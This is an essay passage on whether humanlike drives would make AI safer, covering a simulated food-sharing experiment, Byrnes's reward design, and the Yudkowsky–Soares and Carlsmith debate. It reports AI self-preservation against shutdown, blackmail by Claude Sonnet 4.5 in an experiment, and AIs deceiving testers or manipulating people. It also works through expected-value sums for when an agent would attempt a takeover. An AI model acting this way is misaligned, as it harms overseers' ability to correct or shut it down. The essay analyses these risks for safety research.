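*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) describes an experiment that comes close to testing this, based on capuchin monkeys, which sometimes share food through a mesh. One simulated agent, the possessor, could eat food or pass it to a partner that could do nothing for itself. At each step, an agent with high energy had a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, where it stayed until it got food. Some possessors were rewarded based only on their own energy. Others had the same reward but could also see the partner's energy. For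 a third group, half of the partner's need counted as part of the possessor's own.

A drop from high to low energy adds about 2.94 to an agent's need. When the possessor's energy is high and the partner's is low, passing the food instead of eating it gives the possessor a 10% risk of dropping, which raises its expected need by 0.29. A possessor that merely sees the partner's state has only this increase to consider, so it should eat. If the possessor shares half the partner's need, passing the food also relieves its own need by 1.47.

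Accordingly, simulated agents that had food but could only observe their partner almost never shared it, while those with a shared need often did. In a harder version, the agent with the food had to carry it along a row of five positions and judge its partner's energy from the partner's outward expression. Both agents survived for an average of 356 steps with observation alone, 2,147 with a shared need, and 2,625 with both.

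The possessor first learned how its own expressions corresponded to its energy level, then used what it had learned to read its partner's expression. This worked because Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same way of expressing need. The method resembles the shortcut to empathy that Yudkowsky and Soares describe in "Human Values Are Contingent", and it has the same limitation. A robot that flashes a light when its battery is low would learn little from its own signals about what a pale face means.

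The researchers wrote concern for the partner into the reward, so the agents did not develop it themselves. It still created a small conflict of motives. When both agents are low on energy, the agent with the food has a reason to eat it and a reason, half as strong, to share it.

The argument about Ahmed applies only partly to language models, because pretraining leads them to adopt the behaviour they observe, including kindness. The more a model's behaviour comes from reward, the more strongly the argument applies.

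### Writing social drives into the reward

Byrnes expects a future kind of AI that learns much as he thinks the brain does, but with a reward function that programmers write. He would like that function to include something like human social drives, based on his theory of the compassion and spite circuit. The program would need to detect people, which is the easy part because ordinary software already recognises faces and speech. It would also have to find which of the agent's learned concepts stand for human feelings, and then turn the feelings the agent attributes to people into reward.

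Byrnes wants to give AI two human drives, sympathy and approval, because each might restrain the other. An agent with sympathy alone would want people to feel good, and might strap them to tables and keep them on drugs. The approval drive makes people want to be the sort of person their friends and heroes would admire. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes attributes most of everyday morality to this drive, including the pride people take in following rules when nobody is watching. He suggests that even saving up for a car feels good from the first week because savers imagine what others would think of them.

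If this is right, the approval drive also explains why human inner conflict is so uncomfortable. People can want sweets and wish they didn't, and Byrnes thinks the wish comes largely from imagining what people they admire would think of the wanting. An agent without an approval drive could have two goals and divide its time between them. For instance, if the value of each goal grows with the logarithm of the hours spent on it, the agent will spend five of its ten hours on each, and neither goal gives it a reason to get rid of the other. The worker's lasting shame would then depend on a drive that judges the worker's other motives, and a machine could have loyalty and fairness without anything like that shame.

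Programmers can't get the same result just by rewarding good behaviour. If someone secretly presses a reward button whenever they see a robot follow the rules, Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be seen following the rules. Human approval works differently in his theory because the reward depends on what a person is thinking, including thoughts about people who aren't there.

Nobody knows how to write this code. The circuit is still speculative, and a machine's concept of sadness has no label that a programmer could look up. The drives might also attach to the wrong things, leaving the agent indifferent to some people or devoted to the welfare of teddy bears. A very capable agent that wanted admiration could get it by manipulating its admirers. Byrnes also worries that human honesty may depend on a faint fear of being caught, which a sufficiently powerful agent would have no reason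 to feel. He has argued both sides and now thinks some kinds of pride would survive a great imbalance of power, but only in an agent with the right design. Human drives also shape a child who grows up slowly, in a human body, among people of similar strength, so the same reward could produce quite different desires in a machine.

Byrnes would leave out the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering and in picking fights. In his scheme, this might only require fixing one setting so that the agent never classifies anyone as an enemy. The agent could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victim. He also sees no use for lust, loneliness or the wish to be feared. But in his theory, people understand a feeling in others partly by having it themselves, so an agent with no capacity for spite might fail to recognise it. He allows that a little spite may have to stay in, perhaps only during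 training.

### The argument from strange drives

All this effort assumes that a machine with humanlike motives would be safer than one without them. Yudkowsky and Soares give the best-known reason to think so in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument has roughly these premises:

1. AIs built by anything like present methods will have a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training.
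2. The world that such an AI would like best is one that humans would consider worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI would be able to take over the world and would then pursue what it likes best with great force.

If all three premises are true, building a superintelligence by present methods ends in catastrophe. The first premise draws on evolutionary mismatch. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet humans invented contraception. Their taste for energy-rich food also led them to invent ice cream, which an observer of early humans could not easily have predicted.

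The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied to the book in an essay written shortly before he joined Anthropic. He sees the argument as a version of an older worry, that an AI's values must be *exactly* right because a powerful optimiser will magnify any error, whether that error is a strange drive or a slightly mistaken version of human values.

Carlsmith first replies that natural selection could not have made human ancestors want genetic fitness directly, because they had no concept of it. A language model, by contrast, learns what people mean by honesty and helpfulness early in pretraining, before developers try to make it honest or helpful. Carlsmith admits that a model can have the concept of honesty without being motivated to be honest, but training can at least build on the concept. He adds that models trained with fairly simple methods have behaved well in many situations they were not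 trained on.

His second reply is that people need an AI that follows instructions safely, not one they would trust to run the universe, and he thinks this leaves more room for strange values. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some odd cases. The second AI may still refuse to lie in the cases that matter, just as two honest people can disagree about unusual examples and both be trustworthy. Similarly, image classifiers recognise most new photographs of cats, even though engineers can fool them with altered pictures that would not fool a person.

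How accurate an AI's concept needs to be depends on how the AI uses it. A roughly correct idea of cats is enough to recognise one, but an agent trying to produce the most catlike image possible would push the idea to extremes, where small errors matter much more. Carlsmith hopes that a rule against lying can work like recognition, as a filter that rejects certain acts. An agent with such a rule won't lie today even to prevent itself from telling five lies later, so it isn't trying to maximise honesty in the world.

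He also objects that an agent can want some power without deciding to seize it. Suppose an agent values a successful takeover at 10 and a failed one at −50, and dislikes the act itself by 5. With a 90% chance of success, the expected value of trying is 9 − 5 − 5 = −1, so the agent doesn't try. With a 99% chance, it is 9.9 − 0.5 − 5 = 4.4, so the agent does. Yudkowsky and Soares are thinking of an AI so capable that success is nearly certain. Carlsmith is most concerned with the less capable systems that come earlier, which he hopes could help people make later ones safe.

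These replies weaken the step from strange drives to certain catastrophe, but they don't establish that the drives are harmless. Carlsmith concedes that the motives of present models would quite plausibly look alien if we understood them. Alien motives make behaviour in new situations harder to predict, and make an AI more likely to behave well during tests only to mislead the testers. People will also want agents that pursue long-term results, such as profits over ten years, and any rule that forbids some methods gives such an agent a reason to look for a harmful method the rule doesn't mention. If the rule is too weak, the agent will break it under pressure, and if it is too strong, the agent may be too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith calls relying on alien superintelligences to refuse power "extremely dangerous" and wants researchers to find an alternative before anyone has to try it.

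### The hazards of a faithful copy

Making an AI's motives more human would not remove the danger of a takeover. Carlsmith points out that the usual argument for expecting one also applies to an AI with perfect human values. An AI that cared about the long-term future and could easily take control would have good reason to do so rather than leave that future to humans who disagree with one another.

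Ordinary human values are also far from perfect. A faithful copy of human motivation would include spite, so it might accept a loss to hurt someone who had insulted it. It would also seek status. People mostly have to earn respect because they can't force others to give it, but a superintelligence might be able to. Human kindness developed among people of roughly similar power, and many rulers have become cruel when nobody could stop them.

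Fear of death may be the worst of these to copy. In the earlier calculation, the agent with a 90% chance of success did not rebel. Suppose its overseers now plan to switch it off, and a survival drive adds 8 to the value of a successful takeover, which would prevent the shutdown. The sum becomes 16.2 − 5 − 5 = 6.2, and the agent rebels. Carlsmith notes that humans resist being killed and being brainwashed, but an AI's developers need to be able to switch it off and change its values. The self-preservation that Man and Damasio recommend as the basis of intelligence is therefore close to what safety researchers most want to avoid. A robot could perhaps protect its battery without resisting shutdown, but only if its designers kept those two drives separate.

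Choosing needs that can be satisfied may not make a machine safer, because it could still have a reason to keep acquiring resources. Keramati and Gutkin's antelope stops drinking when it reaches its target, unlike an agent that wants as much of something as possible, but staying at a target for years requires a secure supply. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could always use a little more matter and energy to get what it wants more reliably, and that applies even if all it wants is a full battery. A strong preference for early rewards would weaken this motive, but it would also make the agent plan badly.

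Models already pose some of this hazard, even though nobody deliberately gave them drives. In an experiment, stronger desperation made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to commit blackmail, which suggests that a model can learn dangerous human reactions from text. An assistant that reasons like a person might also conclude that it is being mistreated, because a person would have good reason to object to working without pay or rest for an employer who could rewrite their values.

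So humanlike motives are not enough to make a machine safe, and if Carlsmith is right, they are not necessary either. Copying only some human drives looks better than copying all of them or none, but it assumes that the chosen drives still work without the others. Byrnes's doubt about removing spite is one reason to be careful about that assumption.

### What would change their minds

Carlsmith wants researchers to train AIs on one set of situations and measure how they behave in others. It would count heavily against his view if small differences between an AI's idea of honesty and the human one regularly led the AI to seek power when it got the chance. He says he has seen no good argument that they would, and would like to see one. He also insists that evidence should count in both directions. Anyone who took the threats made by Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a sign that safe AI is hard to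 build should take the rarity of such incidents as a sign that it is easier. In late 2025, he knew of no model that had decided its ideal world would be worthless to humans and begun to scheme for that reason, but he warned that this could change quickly.

Yudkowsky and Soares would give less weight to good behaviour in weaker systems, because they think a superintelligence would constantly face situations unlike anything in its training. They would presumably be more impressed by good behaviour that lasted through a large increase in ability, or by a method of reading an AI's motives well enough to predict what it would do with new options. The most informative test would be to give an AI a real chance to take over, but nobody can do that safely. Carlsmith suggests a partial workaround, in which developers increase an AI's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, test it thoroughly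 at that level, and then widen its options without making it more capable. These tests would still be worthless if the AI were hiding its aims, so researchers would need a separate way to detect that.

Byrnes's claim about agents trained by reward is easier to test on a small scale. Researchers could train an agent that has no social drives among people who reward it for cooperating, then give it a chance to gain by harming one of them once it has learned that nobody will find out. If such agents reliably refrained from harm, that would count against his argument about Ahmed. Researchers could run the same test on an agent with sympathy and approval written into its reward, repeating it as the agent becomes more powerful than the people around it. They should also test any agent that has a drive to survive when the person it could harm is about to switch it off.
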